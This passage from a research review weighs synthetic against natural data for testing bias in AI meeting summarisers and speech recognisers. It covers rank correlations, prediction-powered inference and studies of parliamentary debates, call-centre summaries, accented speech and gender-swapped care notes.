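| Financial texts | Companies | 0.94–0.95 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Fact-checked statements | News sources | 0.88–0.97 | 0.74–0.92 |

Of the 30 correlations in this table, 18 are above 0.9. The team reports that other models show the same pattern. The two lowest, 0.74 and 0.80, come from the instruction-tuned model in English. That model is closer to what companies build into products, so its correlations matter more. A correlation of 0.74 means the synthetic scores account for about 55% of the variation in the natural ones.

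These results are still impressive, because tweets are very different from the journalistic sentences GPT-5.1 wrote. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that the bias depends much more on what a model associates with a name than on the wording around it. If the same holds for meetings, swapping Maria for Mario in generated transcripts should reveal much the same preferences as doing so in natural ones.

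### From sentences to meetings

Elbouanani and colleagues tested models that read one sentence and picked a label, whereas a meeting summariser reads thousands of words and writes free text. They warn against applying their findings to free text and say it's unclear whether a longer input would strengthen or weaken the bias.

GPT-5.1 rewrote the natural sentences that contained distracting details, such as a person's gender or a specific policy. The same model wrote the synthetic sentences, so the rewriting may have made the two sets more alike.

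The Russian and Chinese figures are weak evidence about text that people wrote in those languages, because they compare translations with translations. The team translated its input sentences with DeepL and had native speakers check the results. In eight of the ten comparisons, the correlation is higher in Chinese than in English. Translation may have removed some of the differences between the natural and the generated wording.

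High correlations are also easier to get when the scores are far apart. In the full audit, politicians' scores ran from +0.55 for Jacinda Ardern to −0.87 for Donald Trump. A test that compares women with men has only two groups, and two points always lie on a straight line. Someone testing with meeting transcripts would have to calculate the correlation across many jobs, scenarios or summarisers for it to be useful.

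A model might misgender speakers at different rates in generated and natural text even if its preferences were the same in both, because generated conversations can contain far fewer clues to a speaker's gender.

### Quick bias tests and realistic tasks

Other researchers have found almost no agreement between constructed tests and more realistic ones. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) started with a common quick test. It gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probability that the next word is male ("he", "his") with the probability that it is female. They used 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male.

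They then had models write three kinds of longer text about people in the same occupations: bedtime stories, user profiles for product designers and short passages for learners of English. They classed each text as being about a man or a woman by counting its pronouns. They calculated three measures for both the quick test and the longer texts:

- **Neutrality:** how far an occupation is from an even split between men and women, in either direction.
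- **Skew:** how far the results lean towards men overall.
- **Stereotype:** how much more often the gender matches the occupation's majority than goes against it.

The next table shows how well the quick test's ranking of the models matched their ranking on each longer task. The match is measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
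|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Passages for learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. In the quick test of neutrality, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased of three sizes of Llama 2. It was also the least biased in three of the nine results for longer texts, as would be expected by chance. Results on the longer tasks didn't predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

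Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) had reached the same conclusion in a draft with the same title, using a different quick test to measure stereotypes. In that test, models had to identify who "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about, for example, a physician and a secretary.

The evidence is limited because the study covers nine models but next-word probabilities were available for only seven, so the correlations in the table rest on those seven. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and the 95% interval around a value of 0.12 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. Nine weak correlations are more convincing than one, but they aren't independent, since they all come from the same seven models. Lum and colleagues accordingly conclude only that there isn't yet evidence to justify relying on the quick tests.

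### Why the two studies disagree

| | Elbouanani and colleagues | Lum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changed between the tests | Where the sentences came from | What the model had to do |
| Kept the same | The task and its labels | The occupations and measures |
| Compared | Names, within one model | Seven models |
| Correlations | 0.74 to 0.98 | −0.39 to 0.57 |

Lum and colleagues didn't use natural data on either side of their comparison. They wrote their own prompts for the longer texts and say they haven't validated these prompts for realism. Their result is therefore a reason to be wary of replacing a real task with a quick substitute, but it provides little evidence about generated inputs.

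This is fairly encouraging for synthetic transcripts, because a summariser given one does the same task it does in real use. Having the model complete "the surgeon said that" would give much weaker evidence about its meeting summaries. But results on the longer tasks also failed to predict one another, so a finding about summaries may not hold for the task lists or follow-up emails that the same product writes.

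The studies also ranked different things. Suppose models A and B both favour Sweden over Algeria, but A shows the stronger preference in short sentences and B in long texts. Each model then ranks the countries the same way in both settings, as Elbouanani and colleagues found for names, but the order of the models by strength of preference reverses. This can't explain all of the disagreement between the studies, because Lum and colleagues also compared occupations within each Llama 2 model, and again the quick test didn't predict the results for longer texts.

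Noise probably contributed to the low correlations, since random error in either test reduces them. The main quick test used one phrase per occupation, and its results changed considerably with the wording, whereas Elbouanani and colleagues generated about 1,000 sentences per task. But the correlations stayed low even after averaging over ten wordings, so the change of task seems the most likely explanation.

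### Synthetic voices and recorded speech

Speech researchers can compare synthetic and natural inputs more directly, because a computer voice can read the same sentence as a person. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) used 507 Turkish sentences that volunteers had recorded for the Common Voice collection. The researchers generated copies in a ready-made "stock" voice and in a clone of the volunteer's own voice, based on another recording of them. They also added the original recording's "channel", meaning its background noise and microphone sound, to some copies.

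They ran six speech recognisers on the originals and the copies and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. From this they calculated what each synthetic set is "worth" in real recordings. If $W$ is a recogniser's error rate on all the real recordings, $W(S)$ its rate on the synthetic set and $\hat W(n)$ its rate on $n$ real recordings drawn at random, the worth is the $n$ for which

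$$E\,|\hat W(n) - W| = |W(S) - W|,$$

averaged over the recognisers. A synthetic set worth nine recordings therefore misses the true error rate by as much as a random sample of nine real recordings would on average.

| Generator and version | Gap in error rate (points) | Correlation of sentence difficulty | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 5.8 | 0.38 | 9 |
| XTTS, stock voice with channel | 1.9 | 0.35 | 45 |
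| Chatterbox, clone | 3.4 | 0.55 | 21 |
| Chatterbox, clone with channel | 1.4 | 0.50 | 122 |
| VoxCPM2, clone | 10.2 | 0.62 | 3 |
| The same sentences, as recorded | 0 | 1 | 251 |

(The 507 recordings are worth only 251 because the team chose them for how well it could match the speakers, not at random.)

The figure of 122 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 49 to 239, and it fell to 70 when the team used 19 recognisers. On VoxForge, another collection of Turkish recordings, cloning made the Chatterbox set as useful as about 50 real sentences, up from 8. So cloning and matching the channel can help a lot, but even then 507 synthetic sentences are only as useful as roughly 50 to 120 real ones.

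Synthetic speech did better at ranking the recognisers. Every Chatterbox set put the six recognisers in the same order as the Common Voice recordings. With 19 recognisers, Kendall's tau was still 0.80 for the XTTS stock voice, although that set was only as useful as ten recordings for estimating the error rate. A set that is nearly useless for estimating the error rate can therefore still help a developer tell which of two recognisers is better. However, Tuncer and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, 2M-BELEBELE, in which replacing human recordings with synthetic ones made the ranking of three recognisers unreliable.

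With the XTTS stock voice, 24% of the combinations of recogniser and sentence had an error on the synthetic version but none on the recording. A developer who finds a fault with synthetic audio should therefore check it on a person's voice before fixing it.

All these sentences were read aloud, and read speech is easier to imitate than a meeting. A fairness test also needs synthetic speech that is equally realistic for every group of speakers. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of English-speaking children with synthetic child speech generated from the same transcripts. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

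On recordings of adults with non-native accents, the same recogniser had an error rate of 4.1%. Someone who tested it only on synthetic children's speech would conclude that it works about as well for children as for those adults, when its error rate on real children's speech is more than five times as high. The sentences differ between the children and the adults, and the comparison of real with synthetic children's speech covers only one recogniser and one voice generator, but the example shows how a synthetic test can hide a group's disadvantage.

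The voices in OSynth, the dataset of invented companies, come from the same family of generators, Qwen3-TTS. Porada and colleagues acknowledge that the voices can sound as if they are reading aloud, and advise using the recognition figures only for comparisons within the dataset.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

The VoxCPM2 clones had the highest correlation of the synthetic voices in the table and were as informative as three recordings. They showed which sentences are hard to recognise, but the recognisers made too few errors on every sentence.

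The same can happen with bias scores. Suppose a tester measures how much more often, in percentage points, a summariser misgenders women than men in four languages. The tester uses natural transcripts first, then two synthetic tests. The figures are invented.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C | Language D | Correlation with natural gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural transcripts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | |
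| Synthetic test 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Synthetic test 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Both synthetic tests correlate perfectly with the natural results. But the gaps in test 1 are half as large as in natural meetings, and test 2 shows a bias against men in language A, where the real bias is against women. If the developer's limit is five points, languages C and D exceed it in natural meetings, but all four languages are within it in test 1.

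A correlation measures how close the points are to some straight line,

$$\text{natural gap} = a + b \times \text{synthetic gap},$$

whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. For a synthetic test to give the right sizes, $a$ must be 0 and $b$ must be 1. In the example, $b$ is 2 for test 1 and $a$ is 3 for test 2. Researchers who validate a synthetic test should report these two numbers and the average error along with the correlation.

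If $a$ and $b$ were the same everywhere, a developer could simply double the results of test 1. Finding out whether they are requires natural data from more than one language or system. Tuncer and colleagues propose a sensible check that fits the line using all the recognisers except one, predicts the error rate of the one left out, and repeats this for each recogniser.

The comparison by Elbouanani and colleagues can't show whether names affect the model's answers more in synthetic or natural sentences, because it relies on correlations and because their formula divides by the standard deviation within each sentence. If every name's effect were ten times smaller in the synthetic sentences, the bias scores would be the same.

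The average size of the audit's bias scores was 0.203 in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. Because the standardised scores have the same spread in every sentence, whatever the language, the larger English average shows that the model favours the same names more consistently from one sentence to the next. It doesn't necessarily mean that names change the model's answers by more in English.

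### OSynth's check on eight real meetings

Porada and colleagues checked part of their results on natural recordings. In OSynth, summaries generally improved when the software had material beyond the meeting's audio. To test this with real speech, the team used two series of four meetings from the AMI corpus. Gemini summarised each meeting first from the audio alone, then from the audio plus the meeting's title and Gemini's own output from earlier meetings in the series.

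With the extra material, the judge model's average score for faithfulness to the meeting rose from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5, while coherence stayed at 5.00. The team treats this as support for the direction of the effect, not as a measure of its size.

There is little evidence even for the direction of the change. If the judge gave whole-number scores, the rise in the average from 3.50 to 3.63 across eight meetings means the total rose from 28 points to 29. A one-point gain on one summary would explain the improvement. The improvement also agrees only partly with the synthetic results. On synthetic meetings, the OpenAI system's faithfulness score rose from 3.10 to 3.40, but the Gemini system's fell slightly when it received the full set of material.

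Using the AMI recordings also made the check easier to pass, because OSynth's software had revised its transcripts to resemble AMI. The check concerned the quality of summaries, so it can't show whether a bias found in synthetic transcripts would also appear in natural ones.

The team couldn't check its most precise measures, such as whether a task goes to the right person, because real corpora have no hidden record of the correct answers. A check for misgendering would be easier in this respect because the ICSI corpus, for example, lists the sex of its speakers.

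### Correcting a judge model with a small human sample

Suppose a company has permission to use a few thousand natural meetings but can pay people to score only 100 of the summaries. A judge model can score all the summaries, but it makes some errors. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of scores. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), researchers increasingly use it to evaluate AI systems.

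In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026), the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} (Z_i - \lambda g_i).$$

For gender mistakes, $Z_i$ is 1 if people found a mistake in summary $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $g_i$ is the judge's verdict on the same summary. People scored $L$ summaries, and a larger set of $U$ other summaries has only the judge's verdicts, $g_j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula starts with the rate of mistakes the judge found in the $U$ summaries and corrects it by how much the judge's rate was too low or too high on the $L$ summaries.

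For example, the judge flags 14% of 2,000 summaries. In another 100, people find mistakes in 20 summaries, and the judge flags 13, 12 of them correctly. The judge's rate is 7 points too low on those 100, so the corrected rate is $14\% + 7\% = 21\%$. The standard error is about 3.0 points, compared with 4.0 for the 100 human scores alone. Having people score about 75 more summaries would reduce the error by the same amount.

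The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is biased, as long as $\lambda$ is fixed in advance. But a poor judge saves hardly any human rating work. In the Microsoft study, GPT-4o's agreement with people on gender mistakes had a kappa of only 0.14. If such a judge and the human raters each flagged 20% of summaries, using $\lambda = 1$ would raise the standard error from 4.0 to about 5.2 points. Even the best $\lambda$, about 0.14, would leave it at 4.0.

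*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) gives an example from Amazon. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts to 30 human annotations of search results reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 49 human annotations would have achieved. In a separate test with 100 human labels, the method picked the best of three versions of a search system, and a trial with customers confirmed the choice.

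The method requires both samples to come from the same kind of meeting, as does the derivation in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025), for example. If people score only the summaries that look suspicious, a team can't use the plain formula, but statisticians have developed versions for samples chosen while scoring is under way.

Prediction-powered inference corrects automatic scores on natural meetings, but it doesn't by itself correct for unrepresentative synthetic meetings. If all the meetings are synthetic, it gives a good estimate of the error rate on synthetic meetings only. Mixing synthetic and natural meetings doesn't help either. If the 2,000 meetings in the example were synthetic and the judge flagged only 8% of their summaries, the formula would give $8\% + 7\% = 15\%$, although the rate in natural meetings is about 21%.

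In principle, a company could use synthetic meetings in the formula by generating one for each natural meeting, with the same length and number of participants. The verdict on the synthetic meeting would be the prediction $g$ for the natural one. People would score summaries of a small random sample of the natural meetings, and their scores would correct for both the judge's errors and the effect of the synthetic text. However, customers who agree to share their meetings are unlikely to be a random sample.

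### A paired study of meeting transcripts

To test directly whether synthetic transcripts give the right bias results, researchers could apply the Turkish team's approach to meetings:

1. Record meetings with consent in several languages, and have participants state their gender and pronouns.
2. Have two different models each write a synthetic counterpart to every meeting, in the same language and with the same topic, length and cast.
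3. Run several summarisers on all the transcripts, with and without a guardrail.
4. Have native speakers score the summaries without telling them which transcripts are natural.
5. Compare the natural and synthetic results for each kind of claim: which faults appear, whether the guardrail helps, how the languages compare and how often errors occur.

Generating two synthetic counterparts for each natural item shows how much of the disagreement between synthetic and natural results comes from chance variation in the generated text. When Tuncer and colleagues generated the same cloned sentences twice, the difficulty of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.69. Chance variation therefore explains part of why the clones' correlation with real recordings was only about 0.5.

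Researchers could also add features to the synthetic transcripts one at a time, such as interruptions, hesitations or more clues to gender. If the gap in misgendering disappeared once the number of clues matched, developers would know what to fix.

It is unclear whether anyone has compared bias results from generated and natural meeting transcripts. In the closest work, Devanatha and colleagues paired generated calls with recorded ones but didn't measure bias, and Elbouanani and colleagues measured bias but only in sentences.

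The study wouldn't have to be very large. If the natural and synthetic versions got different scores in 20% of pairs, measuring the difference between their error rates to within 10 percentage points would take about 77 pairs per language, and to within 5 points about 307. The ICSI corpus has 75 meetings, so researchers could try a rough version in English without new recordings. Because the same people appear in many of those meetings, the margin would be wider than 10 points. Most other languages would need new recordings.

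## Bias studies on real transcripts and recorded speech

Researchers have tested language models for bias using records of what people said or needed, kept by parliaments, call centres, employers and care services. Hardly any of these records come from ordinary meetings, but they contain details that someone writing a scenario would be unlikely to invent.

### Who gets left out of a parliamentary debate

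The closest study to a multilingual test of meeting summaries on natural data is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025). It uses 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. Five models summarised each debate in English using four methods, applying each method once to the original multilingual transcript and once to the official English translation. This produced 2,000 summaries.

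Scores on common measures of summary quality barely fall when a summary leaves out a speaker. The team shows this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, gives 0.71 to a summary that leaves Ringo out and 0.62 to a correct paraphrase. The team therefore had another model, Qwen3, reconstruct what each speaker had said from each summary, and compared the reconstructions with the original speeches. With this method, the summary without Ringo scores 0.51 and the paraphrase scores 0.56, so rewording still lowers the score heavily.

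Speaking order affected the scores more than language did. The table gives the scores the team's regression predicts for the first, middle and last speakers in a debate. In the multi-step method, the model summarises each speech separately, merges the speeches' issues, positions, arguments and proposals into four thematic summaries, and then combines those.

| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
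| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, multi-step | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, multi-step | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, multi-step | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The multi-step method made the scores more even, partly by lowering the first speakers' scores. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias. A shorter version of the method, without the thematic summaries, didn't reliably help either. According to the published coefficients, the shorter version made the two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favour the last speakers even more.

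The same weakness appears in much shorter conversations. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check summaries of 192 typed chats between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. About 30% of the summaries missed at least one turn, most often one from the middle.

Speaking order can easily distort a fairness test. If a company's managers open and close its meetings and junior staff speak in between, a summariser that neglects the middle of a transcript will underreport junior staff, even if it doesn't use any information about rank. The parliamentary debates average 25 speeches, but a synthetic meeting with a few short turns has almost no middle, so a test that uses one could miss the problem.

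Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, which the team used as a rough measure of training data, also scored lower. This penalty also appeared when the models worked from English translations, so poorer understanding of the original languages cannot fully explain it. The official translators may have lost some of the meaning. The scoring may also have been inaccurate, because the team compared each reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a program that may handle smaller languages poorly. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and the sample contains few speeches in these languages. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the summarisers themselves treated these speakers unfairly.

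The Claude models also included more of what left-of-centre parties said than of what other parties said. Phi-4's summaries had a similar bias, but only with the multi-step method. When it summarised a debate in one step, it left out so many speakers that any difference between parties could not be measured. Because one fault can hide another, a developer who fixes a summariser should test it for bias again.

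### The same sentences in 21 languages

Cunningham and colleagues used old debates because, they write, the Parliament stopped providing official translations after its sixth term, which ended in 2009. But the translations evidently continued for a while, because the dataset in Lerner and Yvon's *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) runs to the end of 2011. It contains 72,234 sentences, each in 21 languages, and records the speaker, party, committee and country.

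The team had five open models translate the 2011 sentences in all 420 directions and tested whether translation quality depended on the speaker's party. Translation scores aren't comparable across language pairs, for much the same reasons that bias scores aren't comparable across languages. Lerner and Yvon therefore used a Borda count, ranking the eight party groups within each language pair from 0 points for the worst-translated to 7 for the best, then adding up the points. Large parties of both left and right got better translations than outsider parties.

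Testers of meeting summaries could borrow this method. If they rank groups of speakers within each language, a judge that is stricter in Polish than in Spanish can't distort the result. But ranking discards the size of the gaps, so a group that comes last gets 0 points whether the margin is tiny or large.

The dataset itself is less useful for testing summaries. The team had to discard about three-quarters of the material to find sentences that matched in all 21 languages, which left an average of only 2.6 sentences per speech. Also, only one of the 21 versions of each sentence is what the politician said.

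### Distortions in 2,500 real calls

Call centres provide much larger amounts of natural conversation. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) had 20 models summarise 2,500 English calls from 12 industries. The team works at Observe.AI, the company that also produced the comparison of recorded and generated calls by Devanatha and colleagues.

The audit, called BlindSpot, covers 15 features of a call, such as who is speaking and how they feel. For each feature, software labels every turn in the transcript and every claim in the summary, with GPT-4o handling the labels that need interpretation. If $P(c)$ is the share of turns with label $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of claims with it, the "fidelity gap" is

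$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|.$$

If the customer has half the turns but 35% of the claims in the summary, the gap is 0.15. A second measure, coverage, is the share of the transcript's labels that appear at least once in the summary.

| Feature | Average gap | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0.148 | 98% |
| Position in the call | 0.161 | 98% |
| Sentiment | 0.193 | 83% |
| Type of detail, such as a case number | 0.385 | 54% |
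| Order of events | 0.729 | |
| All features | 0.268 | 81% |

The models differed little, with average gaps between 0.258 and 0.289. They consistently gave too much weight to negative sentiment and the early part of the call, and too little to agents' efforts to build rapport.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that summaries omit nearly half of all named entities, but their measure counts types of detail, so a summary that mentions one of five case numbers gets full credit for case numbers. A good summary should give less space to greetings than the call did, so a gap of zero isn't a sensible goal. Some gap also arises by chance. If two speakers have equal numbers of turns and a summary contains ten claims, drawing those claims from random turns would produce an average speaker gap of about 0.12, not far below the 0.148 in the table.

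The team then wrote a prompt that warned against the distortions they had found, and tried it on nine models. Coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points on average and the gap fell by 0.026. Most models also wrote longer summaries, which naturally cover more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini improved with almost no change in length. A judge model rated the new summaries lower for quality, so a developer who relied on it might have rejected the better prompt.

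The audit didn't compare groups of customers. To use it as a fairness test, a company would have to know, for example, which customers were women and check whether their part of the call shrinks more than men's.

### British and Indian job interviews

For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) collected video interviews in English from 100 job seekers in Britain and Ireland and 100 in India to compare the two groups. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the interviews, and the team replaced names, cities and organisations with placeholders. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 as a recruiter would. After technical losses, 95 transcripts from Britain and Ireland and 99 from India remained.

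GPT-4o's median score for hireability was 3.25 for the British transcripts and 2.75 for the Indian ones. For storytelling, the medians were 3 and 2. The published test statistics imply that in a randomly chosen pair, the British transcript scored higher for hireability about 76% of the time with GPT-4o and 80% with Gemini, counting ties as half.

Differences in what participants said could explain much of this gap. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university. In the British group, only 64 were students and half were 30 or older. The questions covered work experience and leadership, and older applicants usually have more to say about both. Everyone in the British group spoke English as a first language, while the Indian participants reported professional fluency.

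Rao and colleagues tried to adjust for differences in language, including vocabulary, sentence length and readability. The British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability. But the adjustment leaves out age and experience, and two of the language measures depend on where Whisper puts the full stops. Nobody independently rated how good the answers were, so the gap may reflect bias, better answers or both. Comparing only students of the same age would help separate these explanations, as would ratings from recruiters who don't know which country a transcript comes from.

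In a controlled test, the team also tried 50 of the Indian transcripts with eight different names each. The names signalled gender, region (North or South India) and caste (upper or lower). GPT-4o's scores showed no significant effect of region or caste. Gender had small effects on two measures, but they weren't significant in follow-up comparisons.

This is mildly reassuring about names, but it can't explain the gap between the two countries because all the names were Indian. Putting British names on Indian transcripts and Indian names on British ones would have shown whether GPT-4o marks people down for seeming Indian, but not whether it penalises Indian ways of speaking English.

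### When a recogniser hears some people better than others

A text-only test leaves out speech recognition, which can also be unfair. To measure that unfairness, researchers need different groups to say the same things, because otherwise one group may have harder words to say.

*AfriBED* (Sikasote, Suleman and Buys, 2026) uses recordings designed for this purpose in Bemba and Nyanja, two languages spoken in Zambia. Translators put 1,000 sentences from English audiobooks into each language. Students then read the translations aloud in blocks of 50, with 80 speakers for Bemba and 127 for Nyanja. The team wanted native and non-native men and women to cover the same sentences.

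All four recognisers made more errors with non-native speakers. The next table gives one recogniser's results in Nyanja as a character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts letters instead of words.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Non-native speakers | 54.6% | 39.7% |
| All speakers | 37.5% | 29.4% |

Sikasote and colleagues conclude that the recognisers are biased against men in Nyanja. For this recogniser, native men and women have almost the same error rate, so the gap between men and women comes entirely from non-native speakers. Background noise may explain part of it, since the team found about 1.5 hours of non-speech in the Nyanja recordings. Non-native men's recordings average 13 seconds, against about 10 for every other group, so they may contain more silence and noise, or these men may read more slowly.

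The sentences don't match perfectly across groups either. The non-native women made only 448 recordings in Bemba and 549 in Nyanja, so they can't have covered all 1,000 sentences. The team also released smaller sets with better-matched sentences and equal numbers of recordings, but tested the recognisers on the full sets. The smaller sets have only six or seven speakers per group, so one person with a bad microphone could noticeably change a group's score.

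Some newer meeting tools skip the transcript and give the audio directly to a language model, so a speaker's accent can influence the model's response directly as well as cause it to mishear words. *VIBE* (2026) tested this with recordings of real people. The models' answers differed more by accent when they gave advice than when they reviewed job candidates. The ranking of models by accent bias was similar on a second collection of recordings (Spearman correlation 0.76), although that collection had only 24 speakers.

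Other results are mixed. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), average helpfulness varied between accents by 0.59 points for one model and 0.14 for another. When a judge model picked the best and worst answers instead, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that nine models were relatively insensitive to the speaker's gender but highly sensitive to the language.

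Gleason, Wilson and Ghosh (2025) found that two commercial voice generators performed unequally across five English accents. So if a model gives worse answers to a generated Indian voice than to a generated American one, the voice generator may be part of the cause.

### From a misheard name to a wrong summary

Recognition errors can carry over into the summary. If a recogniser writes "Siobhan" correctly in one place and "Chevonne" in another, the summary may list two people and split Siobhan's contributions between them. Names seem especially prone to errors. Rao and colleagues checked 30% of their interview transcripts by hand and found that most of Whisper's errors involved names of people, places or organisations.

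Speaker labels are another source of error. According to *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), commercial recognisers usually put simultaneous speech into a single sequence. A summariser using this output may not detect that two people spoke at once, or may miss one of them.

*Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that speech recognition errors in a video's subtitles lower viewers' ratings of the speaker and the content. Readers might react the same way to a summary that quotes a garbled remark, though the experiment didn't cover summaries.

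But language models can also correct or compensate for some mistakes in a transcript's words and speaker labels, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two research competitions. If "the budget is fifteen thousand" appears correctly three times and wrongly once, a good summariser may pick the right figure, but it has no such repetition to use when a person speaks only once.

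No study seems to have tested whether unequal speech recognition leads to unequal summaries. Researchers could do this by summarising each recording twice, once from an automatic transcript and once from a human-corrected one. If using the automatic transcript reduces the accuracy of the summaries more for non-native speakers' remarks than for native speakers', the recogniser is responsible for that part of the gap.

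### Changing the gender in real care notes

Editing real records to make counterfactual pairs is a compromise between natural and synthetic text. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with social workers' notes on older people in London.

1. Rickman selected notes of 200 to 500 words and removed any that wouldn't make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.
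2. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling, then wrote a version of each note with the opposite gender.
3. A program discarded pairs whose sentences didn't have matching word counts, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs.
4. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two older models, BART and T5, summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in its choice of words or topics, but Gemma showed many. Gemma used words about physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, and words about mental health 3,623 times for men and 3,351 times for women. It described men as "unable" 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" while the woman had "health complications".

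The differences arose because the models omitted details rather than inventing them. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases in which any model had added a diagnosis. The omissions matter because councils allocate care according to need, and a vague summary may make a woman seem to need less care than she does.

Rickman's design has some weaknesses. Llama 3 wrote the edited notes and also summarised them, which may have given it an advantage. Each model summarised each note 12 times, but the tests on topics treat every word as independent, so their p-values are probably too small. Rickman also removed notes on domestic violence, where gender bias in the summaries might matter most.

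Measuring tone was difficult too. Rickman tried three programs that score how positive a text is, and one of them gave different scores to the original notes when only the gender changed. Scores from the other two were barely correlated (0.09). Counts of particular words are easier to interpret.

Rickman couldn't publish the records, so language models generated about 400 synthetic notes for others to use. The bias test gave similar results on these notes. It found significant differences for Gemma, in many of the same words as with the real records, and none for Llama 3. This is one of the few direct checks of whether a bias found in summaries of natural text also appears with synthetic text. It supports using synthetic notes to find a fault or choose between two models. But these are short written notes, each about one person, and Rickman doesn't report how closely the sizes of the differences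 matched those from the real records.

### Why gender swaps are harder in Russian

Changing a person's gender in an English note takes only a few edits, mostly to titles, pronouns and nouns. In Russian, surnames and past-tense verbs can change too. "Ivanova was tired and had fallen twice" is *Ivanova ustala i dvazhdy upala* for a woman and *Ivanov ustal i dvazhdy upal* for a man. If the editor misses one ending, the note points to both genders, and a rater can't tell which one the summary should use.

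Rickman's automatic check wouldn't catch this, because a wrong ending doesn't change the number of words. A tester would need either software that checks grammatical agreement or a native speaker who reads every pair.

Meetings make this harder because several people talk about themselves and one another. To turn one woman into a man, the editor has to change the past-tense verbs she uses about herself and the gendered forms colleagues use for her, but leave the other women's alone. This requires working out who every "she" refers to, which the summariser can also get wrong. The edited transcript could therefore contain the same kind of mistake the test is meant to detect.

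### The price of natural data

Confidentiality limits both what researchers can test and what they can publish. Rickman had to work on a secure computer with little graphics memory, which is partly why the notes are short and the models are small. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues can't release their calls either, so outsiders can't check the labels or rerun the audit with newer models.

Removing names from a transcript doesn't fully protect the speakers. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, found that software could recognise people by their wording at least as well in automatic transcripts full of errors as in transcripts made by people. Participants who agree to share an "anonymous" transcript may therefore be taking a bigger risk than they realise.

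Removing names from transcripts can also remove the bias that researchers are testing for. Ramnath and colleagues found no assumptions about a speaker's gender or race in the 192 summaries they checked, probably in part because the chats label the speakers only "Human" and "Assistant". They did notice such assumptions in a first look at another dataset.

Even with names and consent, researchers have to ask participants about their gender, first language or ethnic origin, and it is still hard to include enough people from small groups. If 2% of a company's staff are non-binary, a random sample would need about 21,500 people to include the 430 non-binary people needed to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one. Researchers can deliberately recruit members of small groups, but then they no longer have a sample of the company's ordinary meetings.

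The available natural material also differs from meetings in ways that affect the results. Members of parliament give speeches one after another, and a call has a customer and an agent with fixed roles. The job seekers talked to a camera with no interviewer present, the Zambian students read sentences aloud, and the care notes aren't conversations. None of these sources can be used to test how a summariser handles six colleagues who interrupt one another and partly finish each other's proposals. For that kind of meeting, a good synthetic transcript may be a closer match than these natural records.
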